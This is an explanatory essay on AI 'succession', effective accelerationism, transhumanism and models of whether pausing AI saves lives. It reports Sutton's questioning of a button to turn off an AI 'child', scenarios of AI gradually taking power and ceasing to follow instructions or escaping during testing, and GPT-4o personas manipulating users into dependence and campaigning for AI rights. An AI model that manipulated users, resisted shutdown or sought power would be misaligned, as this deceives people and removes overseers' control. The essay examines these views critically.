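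Richard Sutton, who has publicly defended succession, is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the method of training AI by reward. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025. That September, he argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that succession is inevitable, for four reasons: humanity has no single authority that could decide the matter for everyone, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power over time. He said people can choose to regard the new minds as their offspring and be proud of them.

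Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reposts part of a press interview in which he extended the comparison with children by asking whether a parent would want a button that turned the child off if it did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, he began his answer by saying there was nothing "sacred about human DNA".

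These people's views do not depend on e/acc, and most of them are not part of the movement. Page's quarrel with Musk happened seven years before the first e/acc tweet. Moravec published *Mind Children* when Verdon was at most a small child. Sutton, an academic, came to the idea through his own work on AI. Faggella shares the movement's hopes for machine minds but has called for international steering of advanced AI, which Verdon would regard as leading to tyranny. Musk has said that he founded Neuralink, his brain-implant company, to help humans merge with AI, so he is closer to transhumanism than to succession.

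Vox blurs the distinction between effective accelerationism and transhumanism by listing Garry Tan and Sam Altman among the "tech heavyweights" who have come on board with effective accelerationism. Tan has invested in Verdon's company. Altman once told Verdon on X, "you cannot outaccelerate me", but that boast about speed doesn't show whether he wants machines to inherit the Earth.

### Would it be good if machines took over?

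Supporters of succession start from fairness. Most people now accept that someone's race or sex does not make their pain count for less, and many would say the same of an animal's species. If a machine could suffer and hope as a human does, it would be hard to explain why being made of silicon should make its suffering count for less. Supporters add that such minds might be far better off than humans, far more numerous, and able to live in places where human bodies cannot. Hsu put a short version of this argument to Verdon, saying that something will have gone very wrong if "some ape-like thing" with room for ten items in its working memory is still in charge in the far future.

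Fairness of this kind does not justify succession. It would make it wrong to torture a conscious machine or ignore its interests, and it might give the machine a right to a share of the future. But it would not require anyone to die to make room for the machine, just as it would not require a family to give up its house to a more intelligent one.

The founders are right that humans would not be here if earlier species had feared their own offshoots, but only the surviving branch has reason to be pleased about that. Neanderthals gained very little from modern humans beyond the survival of some of their genes in us. If they had foreseen our arrival in Europe and been able to prevent it, it is hard to say that they would have been wrong to do so.

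Sutton's four steps are a prediction, and even if it is correct, that would not make the outcome good. The prediction could also be wrong, because governments might agree to limit the technology even without a single authority over them, as they did with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The last step is doubtful too, since the most intelligent people are seldom the most powerful.

### Whose decision would it be?

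Successionists have not adequately explained who could agree to the handover. Alexander imagines conscious aliens, more advanced than humans and with hopes of their own, coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would side with humanity if it found a way to beat them. He also argues that it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for preferring that English colonists not wipe out Native Americans. He cares about the right to life, liberty and property, and would be most willing to accept AI as a successor if it did not want to replace people by force.

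Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, makes the point more generally in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He argues that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so handing it to AI now would require force or trickery, and neither would make it right. He allows that a wiser humanity might one day choose to hand it over. But he criticizes successionists for defending the modest claim that some form of succession could be desirable, then acting as if they had shown that whichever form arrives by default will be good.

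Sutton's comparison with children does not help much here. Parents do limit what small children can do, and societies lock up grown children who kill people. Parents also usually know something about how a human child will turn out, because they were children themselves.

Consent could in principle come gradually. Alexander sketches a future in which machines and cyborgs settle the galaxy while humans either stay on Earth or slowly die out, perhaps because artificial partners are more fun than real ones. Nobody kills anybody, and each person makes their own choices. Many people would still find this sad, but it would be much harder to call it a crime. However, it may be difficult to tell whether those choices were free. Kulveit notes that some personas of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, had already persuaded users to spend money on them, depend on them emotionally and campaign for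 AI rights. If later systems are much more persuasive, a human vote for succession might reflect only their skill at persuasion.

### Would there be anybody there?

Even someone who cares nothing for the human species should care whether its successors would feel anything. Faggella's flame is consciousness, so his argument fails if AI has none. Bostrom has written that it would be one kind of existential catastrophe if unconscious machines replaced biological minds. Verdon and a co-author wrote in an e/acc text that a universe without consciousness would be "the absolute worst outcome", so the two camps agree on this point.

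The *Notes* and Alexander disagree about how likely AI is to be conscious. The *Notes* say consciousness appears when intelligence passes a certain level, as water freezes below a certain temperature. Alexander thinks that would be lucky. Anything smart enough to outcompete humans may be conscious, or consciousness may belong to only a small subset of useful ways to process information. In humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, and AI systems have nothing like them. No one has a test that could settle the question. Verdon was sure of the answer in 2022, but he later told Hsu that whether machines are conscious is only now becoming a serious debate.

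A successionist might answer that the potential gain justifies the gamble. If machine minds could bring a million times more happiness than humans, even a 10 per cent chance that they feel anything would look like a good bet. But a gain that large is also a reason to wait. The Earth should stay habitable for something like a billion years, and a century spent finding out whether machines can feel would be one ten-millionth of that time. Waiting would be worth it by the successionists' own arithmetic if it cut the risk of a universe where nothing feels anything by even one in a million. Their main remaining reply is that a delay would become permanent, or that competition makes waiting impossible, and those are claims about politics.

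### Would they care about anything worthwhile?

Conscious successors could still have values that would make everyone unwilling to hand them the world. Alexander contrasts his friendly galaxy of robots, which has art, quarrels and monuments, with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything else into them. The machine would study physics because that would help it make more paperclips, but it would have no use for philosophy or music. Alexander suspects that human music is a by-product of how the brain happens to work. If so, an AI trained hard for some other purpose could easily end up without music.

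He also cares whether there would be many individuals or one. Millions of copies of a model already run at once, which is encouraging, but copies that work together might be more like one individual than many.

Successionists have tried to name what makes a successor worthy. Verdon looks to persistence and energy, while Faggella uses his own term, "potentia", which means roughly the full range of powers that life can develop. Simple measures tend to go wrong when maximised. For example, by one standard mathematical definition, the most complex string of letters is a random one, so a universe that maximised complexity in that sense would be full of noise. A richer idea like potentia avoids this problem partly by being vague, which makes it of little use to the engineers who would have to build towards it.

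Transhumanists often hope to escape these problems by merging with machines and so preserving human values. Alexander is confident that this will not happen by default. He says people have not merged with swords, cars or laptops, although surgeons could put a gun in someone's arm. That overstates the case, because many people live with pacemakers and cochlear implants. His chess example is stronger. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but today the human adds nothing. If the same happens with thinking in general, enhanced humans would stay ahead of machines only briefly, and machines would still succeed humans in the end.

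Kulveit suspects that successionism spreads because it is comforting. People who build AI know the arguments that it might destroy humanity, but they also want to be heroes, and a theory in which their work creates a better species removes the conflict. He cites the physics in the *Notes* as a plausible-sounding argument that most readers cannot judge. A commenter objected that one could write much the same essay about people who fear AI, and that it is bad form to explain why opponents believe something before answering them. The commenter is right that a comforting belief may still be true, but such a belief deserves an extra check, and Kulveit gives several counter-arguments in an appendix.

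People who reject succession can still want to change humans. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo called on people to "remain profoundly human". Vox takes this to mean that technology should heal and not enhance, and finds it inadequate because humans have always changed. Farming, for example, changed what people ate and eventually the shape of their jaws. Most transhumanists want a cure for ageing and better memory, but insist that these should go to the people who are already here.

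### One family or several?

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres think these distinctions hide a deeper unity. They group transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the belief in a coming singularity), cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL. Rationalism here means the online community around Eliezer Yudkowsky, and longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, presents their 2024 paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

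Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the movement's racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people persist among those who want to build AGI. The resulting systems, they say, harm marginalised groups and concentrate power while their makers talk about safety and benefiting humanity. They want researchers to work instead on systems with defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols.

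Some of the history is sound. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later served as president of the British Eugenics Society. Ronald Fisher, whose theorem the founders of e/acc rely on, devoted the last chapters of the same 1930 book to eugenics. A biologist at Faggella's symposium expected only a select group to make it to the next stage, a view that would have been familiar to both men. But the extropians held that nobody else should decide what happens to a person's body, a principle that rules out the forced sterilisation carried out under eugenic laws. Choosing a gene therapy for one's child still raises moral questions, but they differ from those raised when a state forbids parents to have the child.

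E/acc has no letter in the acronym TESCREAL, but in Truthdig, Torres calls it a variant of the TESCREAL bundle and its fight with longtermism a "family dispute". The evidence that the two sides are similar is strong. Both want to settle space, use far more energy and keep consciousness going, and both worry about stagnation. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, has argued that if future people are well enough off, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, before he decided that such AI would probably kill everyone.

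Critics reply that the acronym TESCREAL groups together people who disagree about the main question. Ozy Brennan, writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that Torres and Gebru treat different philosophies as a single movement. Hughes and a co-author called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that overlooks how much these philosophies contradict each other. "Conspiracy theory" is unfair, because Gebru and Torres mostly cite what the people they criticize have published under their own names. Brennan's objection is stronger, because many effective altruists donate to prevent malaria and have no plans to colonize the galaxy.

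The grouping explains a lot about why rich technologists talk about galaxies more than about biased software, and in that respect Verdon and Yudkowsky look alike. It doesn't help predict what they will do about AI, since Verdon wants to build it as fast as possible and Yudkowsky wants governments to ban it. In the best example, which Torres supplies, somebody on Twitter asked for a name for people who are e/acc about everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance. Rob Bensinger, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, replied that the existing term was "doomer".

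## Are its transhumanist supporters sincere?

Some of e/acc's transhumanist supporters are very probably sincere. Giulio Prisco came to the movement from the extropian mailing lists, where people discussed mind uploading long before the e/acc label existed, and Verdon says he would happily upload his own mind. But convinced transhumanists seem to be a small part of the movement, and several of its best-known supporters make money from AI.

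### What people have claimed

Katja Grace, who studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote in *What is up with e/acc* that she suspected the movement "barely exists". She wrote it in 2026 after watching a documentary that gave Beff Jezos a lot of screen time. The three or so supporters she had spoken to each had unusual views of their own. She thinks journalists want somebody to set against the AI safety camp and find e/acc more colourful than the real opposition. She guesses that the real opposition is more like an OpenAI employee who has heard of AI risk and never got around to thinking about it.

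The clearest case for sincerity is one reader's impression, posted in the LessWrong discussion of *What is up with e/acc*. According to this commenter, some supporters are "basically transhumanists" who think the risk from AI is small and want AI quickly so that transhumanism arrives soon. The commenter added that there are hardly any of them, but that they have outsized influence on Twitter. In the commenter's view, a much larger group, including Garry Tan, Marc Andreessen and the investor David Sacks, expects more of what earlier technologies brought: better medicine, economic growth and a stronger American military.

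Others claim the opposite, that the grand talk is a cover for business. Mindplex's *At All Costs* argues that visions of utopia seem to serve "merely as a moral ballast" while the largest companies use up energy and pile up capital for their own profit. Citation Needed makes a more personal accusation, that the label lets anyone easily pass for a deep-thinking do-gooder. A reader of Grace's newsletter thought that e/acc had begun as a joke and that venture capitalists had then used its followers for their own ends. If that reader is right, the followers themselves may well have been sincere.

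Verdon tells almost the same story about his opponents. In the Hsu interview, he told John Greer that the heads of the AI laboratories saw how much money human-level AI would make and decided to "instrumentally use this cult" of people obsessed with it to recruit very clever staff. He offered no evidence, but the story is coherent, and it shows how a movement full of sincere people can still serve somebody else's business.

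A third claim falls between the other two. Dodds's *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, published in The Independent in early 2024, quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. He called e/acc a "balm" for researchers who earn "obscene amounts of money" by automating other people's jobs, and who feel better if they see themselves as the heroes of a cosmic story. Such a story comforts only people who believe it, so Hendrycks is accusing them of believing something because it is convenient rather than of lying.

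### What would count as evidence

Nobody can observe sincerity directly, but some behaviour is hard to fake. Supporters are more likely to be sincere if they held their views before they could profit from them, say things that hurt their own business, or say the same things to friends as they do in public. Large personal commitments of money or time are also evidence. A believer in radical life extension might sign up for cryonics, which can cost more than $200,000 for a whole body, or spend a career on ageing or brain emulation (copying a brain in software).

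All of this evidence has limits. People honestly change their minds, sometimes just after changing jobs. A billionaire can pay for cryonics without noticing the cost, and many people who badly want to live longer never sign up because they think it won't work.

A financial stake in AI is weaker evidence of insincerity than critics of e/acc tend to assume. Someone who believes that AI will be the most important technology in history is quite likely to start an AI company or invest in one, so sincere believers will often have the same financial interests as cynics. E/acc supporters also have unusually little reason to hide or be embarrassed about getting rich from AI, because they believe, as Mother Jones describes them, that speeding up profit-driven innovation is a moral good.

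A sincere belief can also be wrong. The chemist Linus Pauling believed in vitamin C strongly enough to take huge doses every day for decades, but clinical trials did not support his claim that it helped cancer patients.

### Would Verdon upload himself?

When Greer asked Verdon whether he would upload himself, he answered, "Oh, yeah, absolutely". He said he is a materialist and thinks a sufficiently accurate simulation of a brain would capture the person, but he doesn't know how accurate it would have to be. Simulating every chemical reaction would take an enormous amount of computation. He also advises a company, which he did not name, that he says has scanned more brain tissue than everybody else combined. It has scanned fly brains so far and hopes to move on to mice and then humans.

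He said his dream is to augment himself while he is alive and eventually run something like his brain on a thermodynamic computer, the kind of machine his company Extropic is building. But he called this a science-fiction future that he was not counting on, and said he doesn't need to live for ever because his influence on culture and technology will outlast him, which brings him peace. He saw "egocentrism" in some longevity enthusiasts, who he said seem to think they are too perfect to lose. When Greer suggested that people in the future might still want his company, he replied that he tweets enough for somebody to train a model of him.

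Verdon's less enthusiastic remarks are better evidence of sincerity than his "absolutely". Someone using transhumanism to sell chips would want to make the prospect sound close, and would be unlikely to insult the customers most eager for it. Verdon's advisory work is weaker evidence, because start-ups often pay advisers in shares, and a company that wanted to simulate whole brains would be an ideal customer for Extropic. His answers suggest that he really does think uploading is possible and would like to try it, but that a wish to live longer doesn't drive him, since he seems content to have his ideas outlive him.

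He was similarly enthusiastic about changing human biology. He said that people on Mars would have to live in weaker gravity, and that they could adapt through natural selection, but with very few survivors and a great deal of suffering. He would rather engineer the settlers' genes. It is hard to see a commercial motive for saying this, since Extropic would gain little from it.

His host had more at stake. Hsu co-founded Genomic Prediction, which screens embryos, and he told Verdon that in 2019 the company had produced the first baby screened for traits that depend on many genes. The episode notes also advertise jobs at Mechanize, an AI start-up run by Hsu's friends. The interview still has some value as a source, but neither man had much reason to press the other on whether his ideals suited his investments.

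### An "instrumental character"

Verdon does worst on consistency, and he supplied the evidence himself. He told Greer that he had opened the Beff Jezos account while working on secret projects at X, Google's research laboratory. He felt watched there, and during the isolation of the pandemic he wanted somewhere to think aloud. He chose the name to mislead people into connecting him with Amazon. He also wanted strangers to judge his ideas without knowing how prestigious his job was.

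Then he noticed that Twitter's algorithm rewarded furious disagreement as much as agreement, which pushed every argument towards two extremes. He decided to argue for the position furthest from the prevailing view, wherever his own opinions lay between safety and "unfettered acceleration". He called Beff Jezos an "instrumental character" created for that purpose, though he denied that it was mere role play. Careful tweets took a long time to write and few people read them, whereas he could send 100 blunt ones in a day. He saw himself as fighting for space in people's minds, because he thinks opinion shapes policy.

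The tweets are therefore poor evidence of what Verdon believes about regulation. His long interviews, in which he is noticeably milder, are a better guide. Deliberate exaggeration is common. A trade union may ask for a 10 per cent rise hoping to get five, but the employer knows that it is bargaining. Beff Jezos's followers in 2022 and 2023 had no warning that he was exaggerating, and some of them presumably took the slogans as his considered opinion.

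His exaggeration was about speed and rules, however, and there is no sign that he made up the transhumanism. He described his old "posthumanist/transhumanist bent" in March 2023, when he was still anonymous, and was saying similar things under his own name three years later. He was recalling his earlier views after founding Extropic, so the 2023 remark cannot prove that he held them before he had a company. Together, the statements do show that his views have been fairly steady since then.

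His anonymity counts in favour of his sincerity, because an unknown account could not advance his career, at least at first. But it also hid a commercial interest. He wrote the movement's principles just before starting Extropic. In November 2023 the company co-sponsored a club night where, as Dodds reports, hundreds of people danced under banners reading "ACCELERATE OR DIE". Forbes had not yet unmasked him, so most of the guests probably didn't know that the movement's founder also ran one of the sponsors.

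By 2026 he openly acknowledged his bias. After predicting that AI would level off for a while because there are only so many nuclear reactors to power today's chips, and that physics-based computers would start the next boom, he said, "Obviously, I'm biased here". If that happened, both his philosophy and his product would succeed. His product also serves his moral measure, the total intelligence of a civilisation, because a chip that gives more intelligence per watt raises it directly.

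He says he builds the chips because of his philosophy, but it is hard to tell whether he favors the philosophy because it suits his business. He left an established career in quantum computing because, he says, his lifespan was limited and he thought he could do more good with efficient AI hardware. He gave up real security, but people also do that when they hope to become very rich, so the move fits either motive.

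### Andreessen, and the people at the parties

Andreessen's case is simpler because he has made few transhumanist claims. In his manifesto, he mostly promises abundance for people as they are. One commenter on Grace's post counted him among ordinary technology enthusiasts, while another grouped him with the investor Peter Thiel among the tech elites who mix techno-optimism, transhumanism and libertarianism and use e/acc to "steal aura" from Nick Land. Neither commenter discussed what Andreessen hopes for in his own life.

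Andreessen's earlier views do not help much either, because he has earned his living from new technology for his whole adult life. He praised software in print in 2011, long before ChatGPT, but he was already a venture capitalist and had made his name in the 1990s as a founder of the browser company Netscape. The best evidence of sincerity would be a case in which he supported faster progress even though it would clearly cost his firm money.

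The lesser-known supporters whom Dodds interviewed want different things. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, dismisses the theology and says that e/acc is about solving the dilemmas people have "here and now". He thinks progress creates the wealth to repair the damage it does. He also worries that AI will soon destroy jobs, especially in countries such as Pakistan and Indonesia, where many people do clerical work for richer countries. An investor in AI gains nothing by raising this concern, so he probably means it.

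Rohan Pandey, an AI research engineer, is the believer in the group. He came across e/acc in May or June 2023 and found that its ethics matched what he was already trying to do with his life. He believes that the work of building AI follows from the "fundamental thermodynamic will of the universe", and that if machines replaced biological humans, this would be evolution rather than extinction. He also organised a gathering of about 65 people. His beliefs make his profession look good, as Hendrycks would predict, but it is hard to see him as a cynic.

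None of the supporters in the article talks about living longer or uploading their minds. Pandey's hopes are posthumanist, since he is content for something other than people to carry on. Any optimistic investor could share Davidov's hopes.

### People who want fast AI so that they can live longer

The wish for a longer life is easier to find outside e/acc. Alex P, in *Alex P's Shortform*, describes spending time in anti-ageing circles, where people are "very hyped" about AI curing ageing and dismiss safety concerns. Their motive is fairly clear, because a person of 60 who expects AI to cure ageing in 20 years may not live long enough to benefit if the cure is delayed by another ten.

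Alex P also predicts that these people should become less opposed to slowing AI down if medicine came close to "longevity escape velocity", the point at which each year of research adds more than a year to life expectancy, or perhaps even if it made tangible progress in that direction. This would be a good test of whether they sincerely wanted AI for the sake of a longer life, because those who had used longevity as an excuse would find another reason to hurry.

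Matthew Barnett is a founder of Mechanize, the company in Hsu's advertisement, which offers $300,000 to $500,000 a year for technical jobs. Mechanize builds environments for training and testing AI models and sells them to laboratories, including the leading ones. Barnett wants to speed up AI because he thinks it will bring enormous economic growth and medical breakthroughs that could save billions of lives. A commenter on Grace's post named the people at Mechanize as rare accelerationists who have really worked out the costs and benefits, and added that they mostly do not call themselves e/acc.

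His record before the company existed is mixed. In a 2023 online comment, he described a future in which AI gradually takes over all work, people hand it power while keeping their titles, and the machines eventually stop following their instructions. He thought this somewhat likely and "very bad". In 2025, after starting Mechanize, he wrote that a peaceful transfer of power to AI would probably be good, or at least neutral. Critics concluded that he had talked himself into a belief that suited his business.

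Barnett accepts that some of his views have changed, but says that he chose his words badly in 2023 and had only ever objected strongly to machines taking power by force. The old comment partly supports him because it mentions human extinction, but it also describes a slow and mostly voluntary handover, which is harder to reconcile with his explanation. Another participant in the argument remembered the founders holding similar views well before the company existed. He may have had the main idea first and lost some of his doubts later, as founders often do.

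### Enemies, friends and jokes

For many supporters the attraction seems to have been social. A shared dislike of effective altruists united them, and Verdon has repeatedly called effective altruism a "death cult". Hendrycks sees e/acc as a reaction to effective altruists' habit of judging other people's morals. On the night OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Christian Lewis, a young AI entrepreneur, posted, "We really are at war now", and blamed the dismissal on a "doomer terrorist". His post sounds more like hatred of a rival group than hope for a cure for ageing, though a man who thought he would die because AI progress slowed might be just as angry.

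Politics drew in others, on both the left and the right. One commenter on Grace's post had met radical leftists who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible so that today's powerful people would have less time to seize control of it. Another saw e/acc as a symptom of right-wing frustration with moralising, at a time when it had become fashionable to seem to have no morals. The same commenter thought most supporters were apolitical people who simply liked new technology and saw banning AI as like banning penicillin.

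Verdon has clearly also thought about the fear of having no control over one's life. He told Hsu's listeners that part of e/acc is realising that people have more power to steer the world than their schools and employers taught them. He says he often gets messages from people who used to be depressed by the thought of AI killing everyone, and who founded a company instead of joining a safety laboratory. People who write to thank him are not a representative sample, but a young engineer would plausibly rather hear that he is needed than that AI will probably kill him.

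Verdon explains his opponents in much the same way. If all your friends are effective altruists, he says, changing your mind means losing your tribe, so your brain rejects the evidence and then makes up reasons for doing so. He is surely right that this happens, and it must also happen to San Francisco founders whose friends and investors all have "e/acc" after their names.

Status and humour are the hardest motives to separate from belief. Santiago Cortés compares how quickly the technology world changes ideologies to fast fashion, and e/acc had a shop that sold hoodies printed with an exponential curve. Grace thinks that some people adopted the label because they enjoyed playing the villain. One commenter believes Verdon's circle has a serious point about overregulation, but says its members shout "accelerate at all costs" because it makes a better meme. Someone who starts posting about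 the "thermodynamic god" as a joke may also come to partly believe in it after a year.

Another motive, given by a commenter who favours AI but is not part of e/acc, has little to do with money or long life. The commenter admits that AI could end in catastrophe but would like to see people build it anyway, because coming so close to creating such powerful beings and then losing our nerve would make a terrible story. Few people trying to sell something would argue this way.

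### How many of them are transhumanists?

Nobody knows whether e/acc's transhumanist supporters are sincere. No survey of e/acc supporters or study of their online networks has come to light, so there is no sound estimate of how many are transhumanists. The only evidence comes from small groups: Pandey's 65 guests, the few hundred people at the club night, and the three or so supporters Grace had met. Grace's readers offered guesses about the different camps, and one who tried to rank them thought the smallest was the camp that wants machines to replace humanity. But these guesses come from LessWrong, a forum where most people fear AI, so they are a poor basis for estimating the views of people who don't.

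Sampling the movement would be difficult anyway, because it has no membership list. Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for higher birth rates and hoped to find allies in e/acc, told Dodds that it didn't seem to have conferences, meetings or foundations. There were some meetings, including Pandey's gathering. One of Grace's commenters remembers large ones in London, which have since stopped, though smaller groups still meet there under other names.

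A researcher could ask people whose accounts carried the e/acc tag in 2023 when they first wanted to upload their minds or live much longer, whether they have signed up for cryonics, and how much of their wealth depends on AI. The most useful question would be whether they would accept a pause that improved their own chances of a very long life. The sample would also need to include people who have since dropped the tag, because those who kept it are probably the most committed.

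## Would a pause cost more lives than it saves?

Whether a pause would save lives overall depends mostly on how dangerous AI is and how quickly safety research can reduce that danger. If AI has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, a year's delay would save lives on average even if it made the technology only slightly safer. If the chance is 1 per cent, the same delay would probably cause more deaths than it prevented, provided that advanced AI would cure ageing and disease.

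In his manifesto, Andreessen considers only the harm done by delay. He wrote that deaths AI could have prevented if nobody had held it back are "a form of murder", and TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire as his examples. "Murder" is the wrong word, because a murderer means to kill. A regulator who makes a company test a drug for another year does not murder the patients who die in the meantime. But those patients still die, and anyone who expects AI to end ageing has good reason to count the people who would die during a pause.

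About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That comes to 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8 per cent of the 8.2 billion people alive. If AI stopped all these deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year pause would lead to 62 million more deaths.

Fortune replied to Andreessen by asking about the lives that AI might end. If AI killed everyone, 8.2 billion people would die, so each percentage point of risk equals 82 million expected deaths. A one-year pause that lowered the risk by one point would, on average, save more lives than were lost to the delay. If the 62 million deaths count as murder, taking an avoidable one-point risk with everyone's life would also count as murder.

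### Building it now or never

Counting deaths leaves out how long people would live after a cure. A transhumanist would rather count years of life, which makes the case for AI look much stronger.

Let L0 be the number of years the average person has left without superintelligence, L1 the number with it if all goes well, and p the probability that it kills everyone at once. Never building it gives people L0 years. Building it now gives them L1 years with probability 1 − p, and otherwise none, so building is better when:

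(1 − p) × L1 > L0

The average person has about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at one in 1,000 a year, about the same as a 25-year-old American's, people would live another 1,000 years on average. The condition then holds for any p below 1 − 40/1,000, or 96 per cent. Bostrom assumes a slightly lower death rate, which gives 1,400 years and a limit of 97 per cent.

This argument is less persuasive than it looks. At a risk of 95 per cent, everyone would die immediately in 19 cases out of 20 and live for 1,000 years in the other. The average is 50 years, more than the 40 people would have without AI, but very few people would take that bet. Bostrom also calculates that the limit would fall to 33 per cent if AI added only 20 years to people's lives.

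More importantly, the calculation compares building now with never building, and a pause is neither. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban with no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, as Bostrom notes. At most, the 96 per cent figure supports an argument against giving up superintelligence for ever.

### How much safer must a year make it?

Consider someone whose risk of dying this year from ordinary causes is m. If developers launch superintelligence today, that person's chance of reaching the long life is 1 − p. If they wait a year, the person must first survive the year, and then survive a launch with a lower risk, p − d. Waiting is better when:

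(1 − m)(1 − p + d) > 1 − p

This rearranges to d > m(1 − p)/(1 − m). The formula leaves out the extra year of ordinary life that waiting guarantees, which hardly matters next to 1,000 years. The table shows the reduction in risk, in percentage points, that would make a year's wait worthwhile for different people.

| Yearly risk of death | Roughly whose | If p is 5% | If p is 20% | If p is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
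| 0.1% | A 25-year-old American | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.8% | The average person alive | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 6% | An 80-year-old American man | 6.1 | 5.1 | 3.2 |

For the average person, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 20 per cent to 19.3 per cent. For an 80-year-old, the risk would have to fall below 15 per cent. If the risk were only 5 per cent to begin with, he should never want to wait, because he would gain less from eliminating it than he would lose by waiting a year.

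The higher the risk from AI, the smaller the share of it that safety researchers must remove to justify a pause. At a 20 per cent risk, they would need to remove about a thirtieth of it in a year to justify the delay for the average person. At 5 per cent they would need to remove about a seventh, and at 1 per cent about four-fifths. Two people who agree about the value of long life and the speed of safety research can therefore still disagree about a pause because one of them thinks AI is more dangerous.

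### Bostrom's operation

In his paper, Bostrom gives the most careful version of the argument for speed. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. The patient can wait for a better surgeon, but each month of waiting brings some risk of a fatal heart attack. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die without some great advance in medicine.

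He adopts a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is so for particular people, here those alive now. In his basic model people face a constant 2.5 per cent risk of death each year until the launch and about 0.07 per cent afterwards. Safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining danger every year. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

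| Share of the danger removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually months or a few years. It is short when safety work progresses very fast, because the work is soon done, and often when it progresses very slowly, because waiting achieves little. The best delay is longest when the starting risk is high and progress is moderate.

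He then changes the assumptions in the case with a 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent progress, where the best wait is eight months. If people care 3 per cent less about each further year into the future, the best wait grows to 2.6 years, because distant centuries of life no longer count for much. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, it is best not to wait at all. If people also value the thousandth year of life less than the fortieth, the best wait is 1.1 years, after which the launch would still have about an 18 per cent chance of killing everyone.

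Bostrom makes short delays look more harmful than they are by assuming a constant 2.5 per cent risk of death each year. That gives an average of 40 more years of life, but most people are fairly safe for decades and then face a steeply rising risk. About 0.8 per cent of people die in any one year, a third of his figure. With 0.8 per cent in his basic formula, the best wait in the same case is nearly 11 years instead of eight months. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because today's population would grow older during the wait, but still many times eight months.

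The correction matters less once the other assumptions are included. If people discount the future at 3 per cent and life after the launch would be twice as good, the best wait rises from zero to a little over two years. Bostrom's finding that waits of many decades are seldom best for people alive now still holds, but launching as soon as possible is often no longer the best choice.

### Fast first, then slow

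Bostrom's more elaborate models support a pause, but a later one than most campaigners want. He expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable of AGI, because researchers can then test that system and use it in their work. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and researchers remove 5 per cent of the danger a year until then. Once the system exists, that rate rises to 70 per cent a year for about four months, drops to 25 per cent for another year, and is lower after that. If the starting risk is 20 per cent, developers in this scenario should pause for about nine months before releasing the system.

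If they could also choose how fast to reach AGI, they should follow what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth" and get there immediately, then pause for 16 months before releasing it. They would still release it nearly four years earlier than otherwise.

The advice depends on the burst of progress, which he assumes and has not measured. It also depends on AGI being safe to keep and study until its developers decide to release it. A system that could escape during testing, or that spies could steal, would be dangerous even before release, and reaching it five years sooner would leave less time to prepare.

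He also models safety tests that more dangerous systems fail more often. Developers then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of following a timetable. In one scenario this lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another it lets them launch two years sooner on average, at a slightly higher risk. Such tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

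Effective accelerationists can quote the first half of Bostrom's advice, but the second half is for the developer of the world's most powerful AI to halt deliberately. He offers neither half as a policy. He lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, and says that his models do not by themselves support any particular measure.

### How much risk is wealth worth?

Andreessen promises abundance as well as longer lives, and the two justify very different amounts of risk. The economist Charles Jones showed this in a 2024 paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*. He imagined a planner who decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone in any year it runs. According to Bostrom's summary, the best number of years depends heavily on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

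A simple example with round numbers shows why. Suppose each year of AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and that people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. Another year of AI then brings a gain worth 10 per cent of a year's consumption and an expected loss worth 6 per cent, which is the 1 per cent risk multiplied by six. The gain is larger, so the planner continues using AI.

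As people get richer, they have more to lose, and an extra dollar does less for them. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the gain and the loss from continuing are then equal. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of happiness, that takes 40 years. By then people are about 55 times richer, and there is a one in three chance that everyone has died. But if happiness levels off towards a ceiling as income rises, the planner may stop after four or five years, having accepted a risk of about 4 per cent.

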